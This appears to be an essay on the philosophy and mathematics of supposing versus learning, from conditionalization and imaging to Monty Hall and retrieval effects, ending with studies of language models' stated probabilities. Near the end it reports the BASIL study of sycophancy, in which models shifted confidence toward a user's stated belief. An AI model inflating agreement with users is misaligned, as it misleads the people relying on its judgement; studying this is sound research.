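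An invented example shows why the threshold matters. A reader gives probability 0.70 to "profit, no lawsuit", 0.20 to "profit and a lawsuit" and 0.10 to "loss and a lawsuit". With the threshold t at 0.85, the reader believes there will be a profit (0.90) and has no belief about the lawsuit. Supposing a lawsuit lowers the probability of a profit to 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, so the reader drops that belief, which violates Preservation. Dropping it seems right, and Preservation seems wrong, because a lawsuit is evidence against a profit. With t at 0.6, the reader already believes there will be no lawsuit (0.70), so Preservation doesn't apply.

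Arló Costa has a different objection to AGM as a theory of indicative supposing. AGM gives a consistent result for every consistent supposition, including "nobody killed Kennedy", which the reader in the earlier example can't coherently suppose in the indicative.

### Partial supposition

One can also suppose something in part, by giving it a temporary credence below 1. For indicative supposing, Jeffrey's rule gives the resulting credences in other claims. In the earlier annual report example, supposing that the report is 60% likely to be accurate gives a credence in the revenue figure of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. Supposing that it is 80% likely, which the reader already thinks, leaves that credence at 0.78.

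The natural counterpart for subjunctive supposing is *Jeffrey imaging*, which takes the same weighted average of the results of imaging on E and on "not E". In *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, Eva and Hartmann (2021) doubt that it works, because it violates monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity requires that if fully supposing E would raise your credence in A, partly supposing E shouldn't lower it.

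The Oswald figures can illustrate the problem if we assume that, if someone else shot Kennedy, the most similar possibility in which Oswald did it is one where he acted instead of that person. Imaging on "Oswald did it" then gives "someone else" zero. If the credence that Oswald didn't do it rises from 0.05 to 0.30, Jeffrey imaging gives "someone else" 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.03. The partial supposition therefore lowers the credence in "someone else" from 0.05 to 0.03, although the full supposition would have raised it to 0.10. Anyone who wants a rule for partial subjunctive supposing must give up either the natural rule or the natural condition.

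Later work made this dilemma harder to avoid. Within a more general framework, every account based on imaging violates monotonicity, and only Jeffrey's rule, which governs indicative supposing, satisfies it. Someone who insists on monotonicity therefore can't distinguish indicative from subjunctive supposing when the supposition is partial.

Full supposition is the same as conditionalization if two assumptions hold. The first is that a rule for giving E a new credence averages P_E, the credences under the full supposition of E, with their counterpart for "not E", weighted by the new credences in E and "not E". The second is that giving E the credence it already has changes nothing. The counterpart for "not E" gives "A and E" zero credence, so P(A and E) = P(E) × P_E(A). Dividing by P(E) gives P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E), which is the ratio formula for conditionalization.

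*On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition* (2024) offers a partial defence of Jeffrey imaging, which satisfies a weaker kind of monotonicity than Eva and Hartmann's. The two kinds are equivalent for any rule that leaves credences unchanged when the supposition adds nothing new, but Jeffrey imaging doesn't always do this. In the Oswald case, the credence that he is innocent is already 0.05, yet supposing his innocence to that same degree cuts the credence in "someone else" from 0.05 to 0.005. That credence then rises steadily to 0.10 as the supposed degree of innocence rises to 1.

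### A causal account

Imaging depends on which possibilities count as most similar, and people can disagree about that. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) uses causes instead of similarity. In its example, Alice supposes that the fire alarm in her office goes off. A fire could set off the alarm, although false alarms are common, and the alarm would cause an evacuation.

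When Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm is on, she conditionalizes on it, so the alarm is evidence of a fire. When she supposes it subjunctively, she deletes the causal link from fire to alarm and then sets the alarm to "on", as if someone had switched it on. Partial supposing can be done in either way, but she sets the probability of the alarm to, say, 0.8 instead of 1.

| | Now | Indicative, full | Subjunctive, full | Indicative, 0.8 | Subjunctive, 0.8 |
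|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Evacuation | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Both kinds of supposing change Alice's view of what the alarm causes, but only indicative supposing changes her view of what caused it. Gebharter and colleagues argue that imaging needs causal guidance because, without it, supposing an effect can change the credence in its cause.

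The dilemma about monotonicity still applies to their account, as a calculation from their figures shows. Alice's credence in "fire and alarm" starts at 0.0049. It rises to 0.005 after the full subjunctive supposition but falls to 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 after the partial one. This drop seems reasonable because the supposed alarm has nothing to do with any fire, so the two coincide only by chance. That is a reason to doubt that monotonicity should apply to subjunctive supposing.

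The direction of causation also matters when a reader draws conclusions from a passage. Take the doubtful post about the finance director clearing her desk. People clear their desks because they have resigned, so if the reader supposes in the indicative that she cleared hers, their confidence that she has resigned is 0.90, which is P(A | E). If they suppose it in the subjunctive, their confidence stays at its overall level of 0.22, because clearing a desk doesn't cause anyone to resign.

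### Supposing, accepting and believing

Swanson describes a standard analysis of supposing in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*. According to this analysis, someone who supposes a claim temporarily adds it to what they accept and reasons as they would if they believed it. Swanson thinks this is mostly right but needs revision. The word "accept" could mislead here, because several philosophers use it for an attitude that differs from both supposing and believing. Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance in a context, and L. Jonathan Cohen describes it as taking something as a premise.

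Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, describes a diner, Zelda, who has worked out the tip several times and keeps getting either $45 or $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five people at the table for $10. She doesn't believe that $50 is correct, but she isn't just supposing it either, because she uses it to decide how much money to collect.

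Three marks separate the attitudes. The entries for belief and acceptance follow Bratman's contrast, which Lennertz quotes.

| | Can you adopt it at will? | Does it answer to evidence? | Does it guide action outside the exercise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Not normally | Yes | Yes, in any context |
| Acceptance | Yes | In part, since practical reasons count too | Yes, in the context where you accept it |
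| Supposition | Yes | No | No |

Acceptance depends only partly on evidence, because a false premise can be useful. Robert Stalnaker explains that such a premise may simplify an inquiry without changing the result much. An engineer can accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's theory is closer to the truth. Newton's laws suit this purpose because they give nearly the right landing spot, whereas accepting that there is no gravity would be useless.

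A supposition needs no such justification. You can suppose that there is no gravity just to see what follows, but you can't suppose it and then leave it out of your reasoning. Arló Costa treats this requirement as part of what supposing is, and contrasts it with learning, where a person may reject a piece of evidence.

Lennertz notes that some authors use "supposition" to mean acceptance. In such cases, the most useful test is whether the attitude guides action outside the exercise. Someone who is prepared to spend money or send a letter on the basis of a claim is doing more than supposing it.

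### What "answer using the document below" requests

The instruction "use this" can't be a request for belief in the ordinary sense, because people don't normally believe things on request. A reader may come to believe the document because of the evidence it gives, but the instruction adds little to that evidence. A reader who thinks the annual report is forged can follow the instruction and still think it is forged.

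That leaves supposing and accepting. The word "using" suggests acceptance, and so does the typical purpose, since the user wants a revenue figure for a loan decision or a presentation, not as an exercise. Similarly, an accountant who prepares a tax return from a client's records takes them as given for this job and acts on them, without vouching for them or relying on them elsewhere. An exam question that begins "Using only the passage below" is closer to a request for supposition, because nobody will act on the answer as a claim about the world.

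Neither attitude settles what a confidence figure should mean. In Bratman's account, a person who accepts a claim adjusts the background they reason from but keeps their beliefs. When asked how sure they are, they can answer from within the adjusted background, which gives P(A | E), or step outside it and give P(A). The accountant could say "95%, on these records" or "78%, given what I know of this client". The instruction to use the document covers how to reach the answer, but not which of these figures to attach to it.

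### A passage known to be false

Users sometimes supply a passage that the reader knows is false, perhaps as a test or as the premise of a story. If the passage states the answer outright, conditionalization (where it is defined) and imaging both give that answer a credence of 1, so the kind of supposing matters only for what the reader has to infer.

Suppose the passage says that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, and the question is who was president at the end of 1963. The answer depends on the kind of supposing. Under indicative supposing, someone else shot Kennedy, so the answer is Johnson. Under subjunctive supposing, using the figures above, the credence that Kennedy leaves Dallas unharmed is 0.90, so the answer is most likely Kennedy.

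Subjunctive supposing is usually the better fit when the reader knows that the passage is false. The reader keeps what they know about earlier events and works out what would have followed, which suits an alternative history or a contingency plan. In indicative supposing, the reader works out how things stand if they are mistaken about the passage. If their credence in the passage is 0.001, the answer depends on that thousandth of their credence, much of which may lie in odd possibilities where other good sources are wrong. If they are certain that the passage is false, there may be no coherent answer.

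Indicative supposing still suits someone who wants to know what it would mean if the passage turned out to be right after all. A lender with a report that an auditor has called a forgery might ask, "If the auditor is wrong and revenue was €412 million, what explains the missing invoices?" The lender needs subjunctive supposing to ask whether the company would have met its loan terms with revenue of €412 million. The lender doesn't need to suppose anything to ask which figure the report gives, because that is a question about textual support.

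## Where supposing and learning give different answers

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that the €412 million figure is correct if the report's revenue lines are true. A week later, an auditor whom the lender trusts completely confirms those lines. It seems that the lender can now be 95% confident in the figure.

Orthodox probability theory agrees. In an essay published in 1763, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Thomas Bayes wrote of the probability of one event "on the supposition that" another happens. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, give the modern rule for learning. If someone becomes certain of E and learns nothing else relevant, their credence in A should become

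P(A) = P₀(A | E),

where P₀ again marks credences from before they learned E. Learning E should therefore take them to the credence they would already have given A when supposing E. This is the older rule that Jeffrey extended to uncertain evidence. It follows from widely accepted axioms about rational changes of belief, and, as with Jeffrey's rule, breaking it can lead to bets that are sure to lose.

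The orthodox rule applies to indicative supposing. Arló Costa quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who holds that taking in information and supposing what the world would be like if it were true are distinct mental processes with different rules. This difference is expected for subjunctive supposing, because someone who supposes that a miracle brought E about learns nothing about E's usual causes.

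Even for indicative supposing, the condition "nothing else relevant" is hard to meet. Along with E, a learner often gains information about their own state of mind or about how the evidence reached them. This can break the rigidity condition, which Jeffrey requires for this rule too.

### Claims about one's own beliefs

The philosopher Richmond Thomason devised an example that Swanson gives as "If my business partner is cheating me, I'll never realize that he is". Someone with a clever partner can reasonably accept this. If 10 out of 100 such partners cheat and 9 of those 10 get away with it, someone who supposes that their partner is cheating should put the chance of never realising it at 0.9. Someone who learns that their partner is cheating should put that chance at zero.

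This example is consistent with the orthodox rule, because the person has learned both that their partner is cheating and that they know about it. Given both facts, the chance of never realising it was zero even before they learned them. However, the example does show that a probability given under a supposition can be useless once the supposition turns out to be true.

The difference can extend to claims that aren't about belief. Soria Ruiz (2017), in *Thomason (Un)conditionals*, describes a new employee whose coworkers only ever nod. The employee thinks, "If my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea." Supposing that they do hate the employee gives a low probability of resignation, because the employee's life will probably go on as before. Learning that they do gives a higher probability, because the employee might then resign.

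In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek show that if one ignores this difference and reads "suppose p" in Ramsey's test as "come to accept p", a rational person would have to think that they know everything and are never wrong. Anyone who accepts p should also accept "I believe p", so "If p, then I believe p" would pass the test for every p. By similar reasoning, so would "If I believe p, then p". Chalmers and Hájek note that the conditional-probability version of the test avoids this result. In the partner example, the probability of realising that he cheats, given that he does, is only 0.1.

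Their argument relies on a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It's raining and I don't believe it" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert or believe it. People can easily suppose it, though, and may have good reason to. Swanson imagines someone with inconclusive evidence of rain who is deciding whether to look for an umbrella. They will get wet if it's raining and they don't accept that it is, but they will only waste a little time if they accept that it's raining and it's dry. To compare these outcomes, they have to suppose that they are wrong.

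On the standard analysis, supposing a claim means temporarily accepting it. This analysis has trouble with the supposition "it's raining and I don't accept that it is." Someone who supposes this accepts both halves. They also know what they are supposing, so they accept that they accept that it's raining, which contradicts the second half.

Swanson's amendment keeps these acceptances in separate compartments. The person accepts the two halves in order to reason from them, but accepts "I accept that it's raining" only because they have noticed what they are doing. Because these acceptances have no shared reason, the person doesn't combine them. Their earlier beliefs stay available, because people use those beliefs partly to reason from suppositions. Swanson thinks this separation occurs in every supposition. Otherwise, "suppose it's raining" would be the same request as "suppose it's raining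 and you believe it".

Robert Stalnaker's earlier reply is simpler. When we learn something, we normally also learn that we have learned it, but when we merely suppose it, we don't. A supposer should therefore consider the claim and what follows from it, and ignore the fact that they have supposed it. A learner can't ignore having learned the claim, because that is part of what they now know. Both replies explain why one can suppose Moore's sentence but can't learn it about the present moment, since learning that it's raining makes "I don't believe it's raining" false.

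Willer (2010), in *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test*, uses these examples to prove that supposing something is not the same as entering a state of belief one could actually be in. Take someone who accepts "If Sally is deceiving me, I don't believe it". When they suppose that Sally is deceiving them, they accept both that she is and that they don't believe it. If this were a possible state of belief for someone aware of their own beliefs, it would also include "I believe that Sally is deceiving me". The state would then be contradictory, even though there is no contradiction in Sally deceiving them.

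The proof challenges Isaac Levi's view that supposing a claim leads to the same state as believing it would, and that this is why supposing helps people plan. A weaker version of his explanation can still hold. Much planning is about matters that don't depend on what the planner knows, such as how much a bridge would cost, and the two states can match on those matters.

Willer also argues that the examples refute *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A, then B". The argument goes that a rational person should reject "Sally is deceiving me and I don't believe it". But this rejection and the conditional would together prove that Sally is faithful, which nobody should infer from her cleverness. The argument is less convincing if beliefs come in degrees. In the example of the partner, "he is cheating and I'll never realise it" has a probability of 0.09. Although nobody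 can come to believe this claim about themselves, they needn't treat it as false, which the proof requires them to do.

Soria Ruiz instead denies that these sentences are ordinary conditionals. On this view, the employee means "whether or not my coworkers hate me, I have no idea". The usual ways of rewording a conditional do fail here. For example, swapping and negating its two parts gives the absurd "If I know that they hate me, then they don't". This view may save the Ramsey test as a theory of the word "if", but the difference in probabilities doesn't depend on grammar. The probability that the employee has no idea, given that the coworkers hate them, is high before the employee learns of the hatred and zero afterwards.

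### A forgery that leaves no sign

A reader of a document, or a language model that answers from it, can say something similar: "If this passage is forged, I have no sign of it." Say that all 20 inaccurate reports in the earlier count of 100 are forgeries, and that 18 of them look genuine. Supposing that the report in the prompt is forged, the chance that the model has no sign of it is 18 in 20, or 0.9. If the prompt also contains an auditor's finding that the report is forged, the chance is zero, because the finding is a sign.

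"Suppose this report is forged" and "This report is forged" call for different answers when the model is asked whether it has any evidence of forgery. They also call for different predictions about anyone who acts on that evidence. For example, if the report is forged, the bank will probably approve the loan because it probably won't notice, but it will probably refuse if it learns of the forgery.

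On the same figures, a model's finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the report is accurate. If all 80 accurate reports also look genuine, 98 of the 100 reports do, and 80 of those are accurate. The probability that the report is accurate therefore rises only from 0.80 to about 0.82. If the model's success rates stay at 0.95 for accurate reports and 0.10 for forgeries, overall confidence in the revenue figure rises only from 0.78 to 0.79.

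### The Monty Hall problem

The way someone finds out about a fact can matter as much as the fact. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, gives the example of BSE, a cattle disease that vets could then diagnose only after death. A cow that has BSE may well be alive tomorrow, but a cow that a vet knows to have it can't be. Hutchison proposes that after observing E, one should condition on the claim that one has observed E, written E*:

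P(A) = P₀(A and E*) / P₀(E*).

The best-known case in which E and E* lead to different answers is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and the contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick. If doors 2 and 3 are both empty, the host picks one of them at random. The host opens door 3 and lets the contestant switch to door 2.

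Supposing that the prize is not behind door 3 leaves two equally likely doors, so door 1, the contestant's pick, has a probability of 1/2. A contestant who sees the host open door 3 must also consider how likely the host was to open it. If the prize is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time, so the probability of both is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the prize is behind door 2, the host must open door 3, so the probability of both is 1/3. The host therefore opens door 3 with a total probability of 1/2, and the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, so the contestant should switch to door 2.

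This answer depends on the host's rule. Hutchison works out the answer for two other rules, the second and fourth in this table, and the same formula gives the answers for the rest.

| Host's rule when the contestant picks door 1 | P₀(prize behind 1, host shows 3 empty) | P₀(host shows 3 empty) | Door 1 after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open an empty door, choosing at random if there are two | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
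| Open door 2 or 3 at random, even if that reveals the prize | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Open door 3 whenever it is empty | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Open door 2 if the prize is behind door 1, otherwise whichever of 2 and 3 is empty | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The supposition gives 1/2 in every row, because it does not involve a host. In the third row, supposing and learning must agree, because the host reveals that door 3 is empty whenever that is true. Hutchison calls such a source of information *persistent*. Under the standard rule, the contestant fully believes that door 3 is empty, but rigidity fails because the probability of door 1 given that fact has changed from 1/2 to 1/3.

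A person who overlooks this can lose money to someone who never lies. In another of Hutchison's examples, a scrutineer inspects families with two children and turns on a green light for every family with exactly one boy, but for only half of those with two boys. Out of eight typical families, four have one boy and two have two boys, so the light comes on for four families with one boy and one family with two. The chance of two boys after a green light is therefore 1/5. An observer who only supposes that the family has at least one boy gets 2/6, or 1/3, and would pay $1 for a ticket worth $4 if there are two boys, even though such tickets return only 80 cents on average.

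Learning something can even lower confidence in a hypothesis when supposing the same thing would raise it. If a hypothesis implies a claim, supposing the claim can never make the hypothesis less likely. Hutchison describes arriving at work during a flu epidemic, 20% confident that both secretaries are away, and finding a note saying that one of them is. "Both are away" implies "at least one is away", so supposing the note's content makes it more likely that both are away. But finding the note makes it much less likely, because the other secretary probably wrote it.

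As an invented example, say there is a 20% chance that both secretaries are away and a 30% chance that exactly one is. A note would appear with probability 0.05 if both were away and 0.80 if exactly one were. Supposing that at least one is away raises the probability that both are from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Finding the note instead lowers it from 0.20 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24) = 0.04.

Hutchison concludes that the orthodox rule is wrong as textbooks state it. One could reply that the rule always required E to include everything relevant that a person learns, so the contestant should have supposed "the host opens door 3" from the start. That supposition does give 1/3. But someone who asks in advance for a probability under a supposition seldom knows how they will learn that E is true, so they can't include that in the supposition.

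### Passages chosen because they match

Hutchison doesn't discuss document search, but a retrieval system, like the host, selects what the reader sees. It selects passages that match the query, so which passages appear depends partly on how the question is worded. This can change how strong the passages are as evidence, even if every one of them is true.

Imagine a hotel with 1,000 reviews and a traveller who thinks its heating is equally likely to be faulty or sound. If it's faulty, each guest has a 20% chance of complaining about a cold room, and if it's sound, a 1% chance. The traveller searches for "cold room", and the system returns three reviews with that complaint. If the traveller supposes only that these three particular guests complained, a fault is almost certain, because three given guests are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely to all complain if the heating is faulty.

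But the search would almost always have found three such reviews, even if the heating worked. About ten guests would complain anyway, and the chance of at least three complaints is above 99%. If the system's choice among matching reviews doesn't depend on anything else connected with the heating, the probability of a fault stays at about 0.5. The reviews are honest, so a model can accept what they say, but it would be mistaken to treat them as a random sample.

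The same thing can happen with a single passage if the query contains the answer. Suppose ten analysts have written notes on the company. If revenue was €412 million, eight of the notes give that figure, and if it was not, one does. The lender starts with a probability of 0.5 that revenue was €412 million. A neutral search for "last year's revenue" returns one of the notes at random. If that note gives the €412 million figure, the lender's probability rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A search for "revenue €412 million" would return a note with that figure in either case, so finding one leaves the probability at 0.5.

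Trusting the passage completely doesn't remove this problem. The mixture formula makes overall and suppositional confidence equal when the reader is certain of the passage, but both must come from the reader's credences after reading it. After the host opens door 3, the contestant's probability for door 1 is 1/3, and it is still 1/3 if they then suppose that door 3 is empty. Someone who supposed this before seeing the host act would give 1/2. Likewise, once a passage is in a model's prompt, researchers can't use that prompt to measure the confidence the model would have reported under the supposition alone. To compare the two, they need a separate prompt that states the supposition without presenting the passage as a search result.

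A passage can also be informative when the reader knows it is false. In one of Hutchison's variations, the scrutineer announces that 2 plus 2 is 5 whenever a certain outcome has occurred, so an observer who knows this habit learns the outcome from the announcement. Similarly, a lender who learns that the €412 million report is a forgery may infer that true revenue was lower, since a company has little reason to forge a figure worse than its real one. If the lender instead supposed that the report was true, they would conclude that revenue was €412 million.

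### What people do

In these cases, a careful reasoner can identify the extra information and allow for it. Zhao and colleagues asked whether ordinary people give the same estimates after learning something as they do when supposing it. Their first experiment involved 40 Princeton undergraduates and five decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The experimenter showed each card for about half a second, too briefly for counting, and the participant then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down.

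For the 20 people in the learning group, the experimenter uncovered one half of the card, for example a green square, and asked how probable it was that the other half showed a dog. The 20 people in the supposing group saw neither half and gave the probability of a dog "supposing" that the square was green. Zhao and colleagues matched each person in the supposing group to someone in the learning group and gave both the same questions about the same decks in the same order. The experimenter chose at random which half to uncover, so the choice itself carried no information about the other half, unlike the host's choice of door. The orthodox rule therefore requires the two groups to give the same probabilities.

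The learning group's estimates were more accurate, differing from the correct probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 for the supposing group. The learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs. A second experiment with 40 new students used decks in which colour and animal were more closely related. In one deck, for example, 9 of the 11 green cards showed a dog. The average errors were 0.13 for the learning group and 0.21 for the supposing group, and the learner was again more accurate in 16 pairs.

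The average estimate was close to 0.50 for both groups in both experiments. This helps rule out the possibility that most of the supposing group confused the probability of a dog given green with the probability of a green dog, as people sometimes do. Since there were four kinds of card, that mistake would have put their average nearer 0.25. The average is otherwise uninformative because the questions covered likely and unlikely combinations alike.

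The third experiment replaced the cards with US states in the 1992 presidential election. Zhao and colleagues asked 60 students how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state. The learning group first watched the experimenter look up the real result for another state on a website. The supposing group supposed that same result, and a third group heard nothing about another state. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered five questions.

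| Group | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the other state's result | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Supposed the other state's result | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| No other state | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who knows nothing can guarantee 0.25 by always answering 0.5, and the supposing group did no better than that. Clinton's results in the two states matched in 60% of the pairs. The learning group gave an average of 0.72 for the matching pairs and 0.50 for the rest. The supposing group's averages were 0.55 and 0.48, so they made much less use of the other state's result.

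With 20 people in a group, only large differences show up clearly, such as the difference of 0.11 between learning and supposing. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.16 for that difference. The difference of 0.02 between supposing and having no evidence has an interval of about −0.06 to 0.10, so supposing may have had no effect, or nearly as much effect as learning. All three experiments drew on undergraduates at a single university.

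The election experiment has a further weakness. By the fifth question, people in the learning group had seen five real results, while those in the supposing group had seen none. The learners could have formed an impression of how well Clinton did overall, and the orthodox rule allows them to use it. Zhao and colleagues report averages over all five questions, so this may account for part of the difference. The card experiments avoid this problem because each question concerned a new deck, so they are better evidence that people break the rule.

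Zhao and colleagues suggest that supposing may fail because people lack imagination. To apply the orthodox rule in advance, people must foresee how an experience would affect them, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what they would believe if lions turned up in their neighbourhood. This explanation fits the election results, where the supposing group's estimates barely moved. It fits the first card experiment less well, because the supposing group's estimates were more extreme than the learners', averaging 0.19 away from 0.5 compared with 0.14. The supposing group was therefore less accurate but not less responsive. In the second experiment, the learners gave the more extreme estimates. Supposing made people less accurate in all three experiments, but the evidence that it also has a weaker effect than learning comes mainly from the election.

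## Whether models' stated probabilities separate the two

In a study by Zhao and colleagues, students gave less accurate estimates when they supposed a fact than when they learned it. A language model might show the same weakness, or it might treat "suppose E" and "this document says E" as the same request. A document's effect on a model's confidence is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model handles an explicit supposition.

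### Following an explicit supposition

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) gave models pairs of sentences such as "Suppose Mark is wearing socks" and "His TV will be working", and asked how probable the second was on a scale from 0 to 100. This wording fits only the suppositional reading. The 144 pairs cover 12 everyday scenarios and come from an earlier study of people. The supposition makes the outcome more likely in some pairs, less likely in others, and is unrelated to it in the rest, like the pair about Mark's socks.

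Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion, answered every item five times. Agreement between repeated answers, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the smaller Llama and about 0.95 or higher for the other three. The models therefore gave steady answers to "suppose" prompts. The answers can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody knows the exact probability that Mark's TV works.

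The models also rated the whole sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". These ratings would match those from the "suppose" prompt if the models judged such sentences only by the probability of the outcome under the supposition, but they didn't match. In Orth and colleagues' statistical analysis, an extra 10 points on the "suppose" prompt went with an extra 6.5 points on the full sentence for the larger Llama, but only 2.1 for the larger Qwen. The larger Qwen also rated sentences about 30 points higher when the first half supported the second than when the two were unrelated. "If the report is accurate, revenue was €412 million" and "Suppose the report is accurate" may likewise produce different numbers, even when the user means P(A | E) both times.

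*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used problems that have exact answers. In its ProteinWorld test, the prompt describes eight invented classes of protein, gives each a starting probability, and specifies how likely each class is to produce each laboratory result. The model then receives the results of up to six experiments and states the probability of each class. A much simpler problem of this kind might have two classes with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a test that is positive for 80% of the first class and 20% of the second. After a positive result, the first class has a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

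When models had to write their probabilities straight away, all five ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less, on average, than an exact calculator that chose its own experiments. Three of the five can write out their reasoning before answering, and when they did, their probabilities came close to the exact ones. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the solver has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but its figures were far off when it couldn't run code, and models without that ability sometimes made up the results. With Python available, Gemini wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

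A current reasoning model can therefore calculate P(A | E) when the prompt supplies the information it needs. The mixture formula for overall confidence requires far less arithmetic than ProteinWorld. If such a model ignores a document's reliability when it states its confidence, the difficulty of the calculation is probably not the cause.

### Why a correct P(A | E) does not show belief in E

The proteins in ProteinWorld don't exist. A model can calculate their probabilities correctly by reasoning from the premises without believing them, much as an exam candidate can answer a question about an urn of red and blue balls without believing the urn exists. The model could calculate just as well from a second prompt that swapped the figures for two of the classes. If a correct calculation showed belief in the premises, the model would have to believe both prompts, even though they contradict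 each other.

A model that believed the premises in a prompt would calculate the same probability as one that merely supposed them. The calculation is therefore no evidence that the model believes each prompt for as long as that conversation lasts, though it may. The difference shows only when a question goes beyond the exercise. If the lender then asks whether to approve the loan, a model that had only supposed the report was accurate should raise the possibility that it is wrong, while a model that fully believed the report would have no reason to.

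Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities fit together. Their questions concerned future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They looked for three faults:

- different probabilities for one event under two descriptions
- a higher probability for a narrow event than for a wider one that includes it
- probabilities for a full set of exclusive outcomes that don't add up to 1

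When each question had its own conversation, the three tested models showed nearly every kind of fault in more than half of the scenarios. When related questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed faults in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

This complicates the mixture-formula coherence check, which uses four separate calls. If the replies don't fit the formula, the cause may be ordinary inconsistency between conversations, whatever kind of confidence the model is reporting. Asking all four questions in one conversation has the opposite weakness, because a model that sees the alternatives together can make its answers consistent by simple arithmetic, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*.

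### Whether evidence in the prompt moves confidence as learning should

Under the orthodox rule, learning E should move confidence in A to P₀(A | E). In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow this rule. They calculated the expected change in confidence from some prompts and measured the actual change with others.

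In one example, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", first without evidence and then after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also named the author first and recorded how likely the model was to continue with the sentence about social observers. Each probability came from a separate instance of the model, so no prompt contained the answer to another.

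By Bayes' theorem, if that sentence is eight times as likely after Austen as after Shakespeare, it should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by eight. In every model, the odds typically moved less than the theorem requires. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average relationship implies a factor of about 2.6 instead of 8. In the smallest and largest models of each family, the odds moved in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases. Larger models followed the theorem more closely, but none of the models tested had more than 15 billion parameters or any chat training.

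The prompts give no reason to doubt the evidence, since the speaker is describing their own taste. Such doubt could otherwise explain these small changes, because it would hold back overall confidence but not suppositional confidence. Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was greater for sentences that were improbable as text, which suggests that it has more to do with token probabilities than with trust. They doubt, however, whether token probabilities capture the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

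All of these prompts present the evidence as a plain statement, without "suppose" or an equivalent. The results therefore show how consistent a model's responses to presented text are with one another, but not whether information has the same effect when it is supposed as when it is presented.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to that comparison, although it studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users. Models gave probabilities for how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. In the baseline prompt for conversations, the model reads "Suppose we know that the following happens", followed by a piece of evidence E, and gives the probability of an outcome X. In the second version, a named person believes the conversation will end with X because E happens. In the third, the user believes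 this.

The table shows where each average shift would move a claim that was at 50% in the baseline. The percentages are converted from the log-odds shifts that Atwell and colleagues report.

| Model | Another person believes X because of E | The user believes X because of E |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
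| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

The baseline wording fits the suppositional reading. In the other versions, E is only somebody's reason for a belief, so it may be false. That alone should make overall confidence in X lower than it was under the supposition, but it was higher in every model when the user held the belief.

The opinion about X could count as evidence, which is why Atwell and colleagues included another person's opinion as a comparison. But the prompts turned E into someone's claim at the same time as they added an opinion about X. The rise may mean that the opinion outweighed the new doubt about E, or that the models kept treating E as given.

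One of Atwell and colleagues' formats avoids this problem. For the conversations, a second set of prompts keeps "Suppose we know that the following happens" in every version and adds the opinion. However, these prompts ask how many times out of ten the model would predict X, and this format produced the least coherent numbers. They compared each model's baseline answer with the probability that Bayes' theorem gives from its other answers. The typical gap was 0.43 in this format and 0.31 when they asked for a probability directly. Even 0.31 is a large error for an explicit supposition. The models had to reply with only a number, and Filbry and colleagues' models also did badly under that restriction.

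Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its most coherent answers to the "suppose" prompts, training it to give the same probability in all three versions. Before this, the user's opinion had a larger effect than another person's. Fine-tuning reduced the difference by about 90%, but it also increased the effect of another person's opinion.

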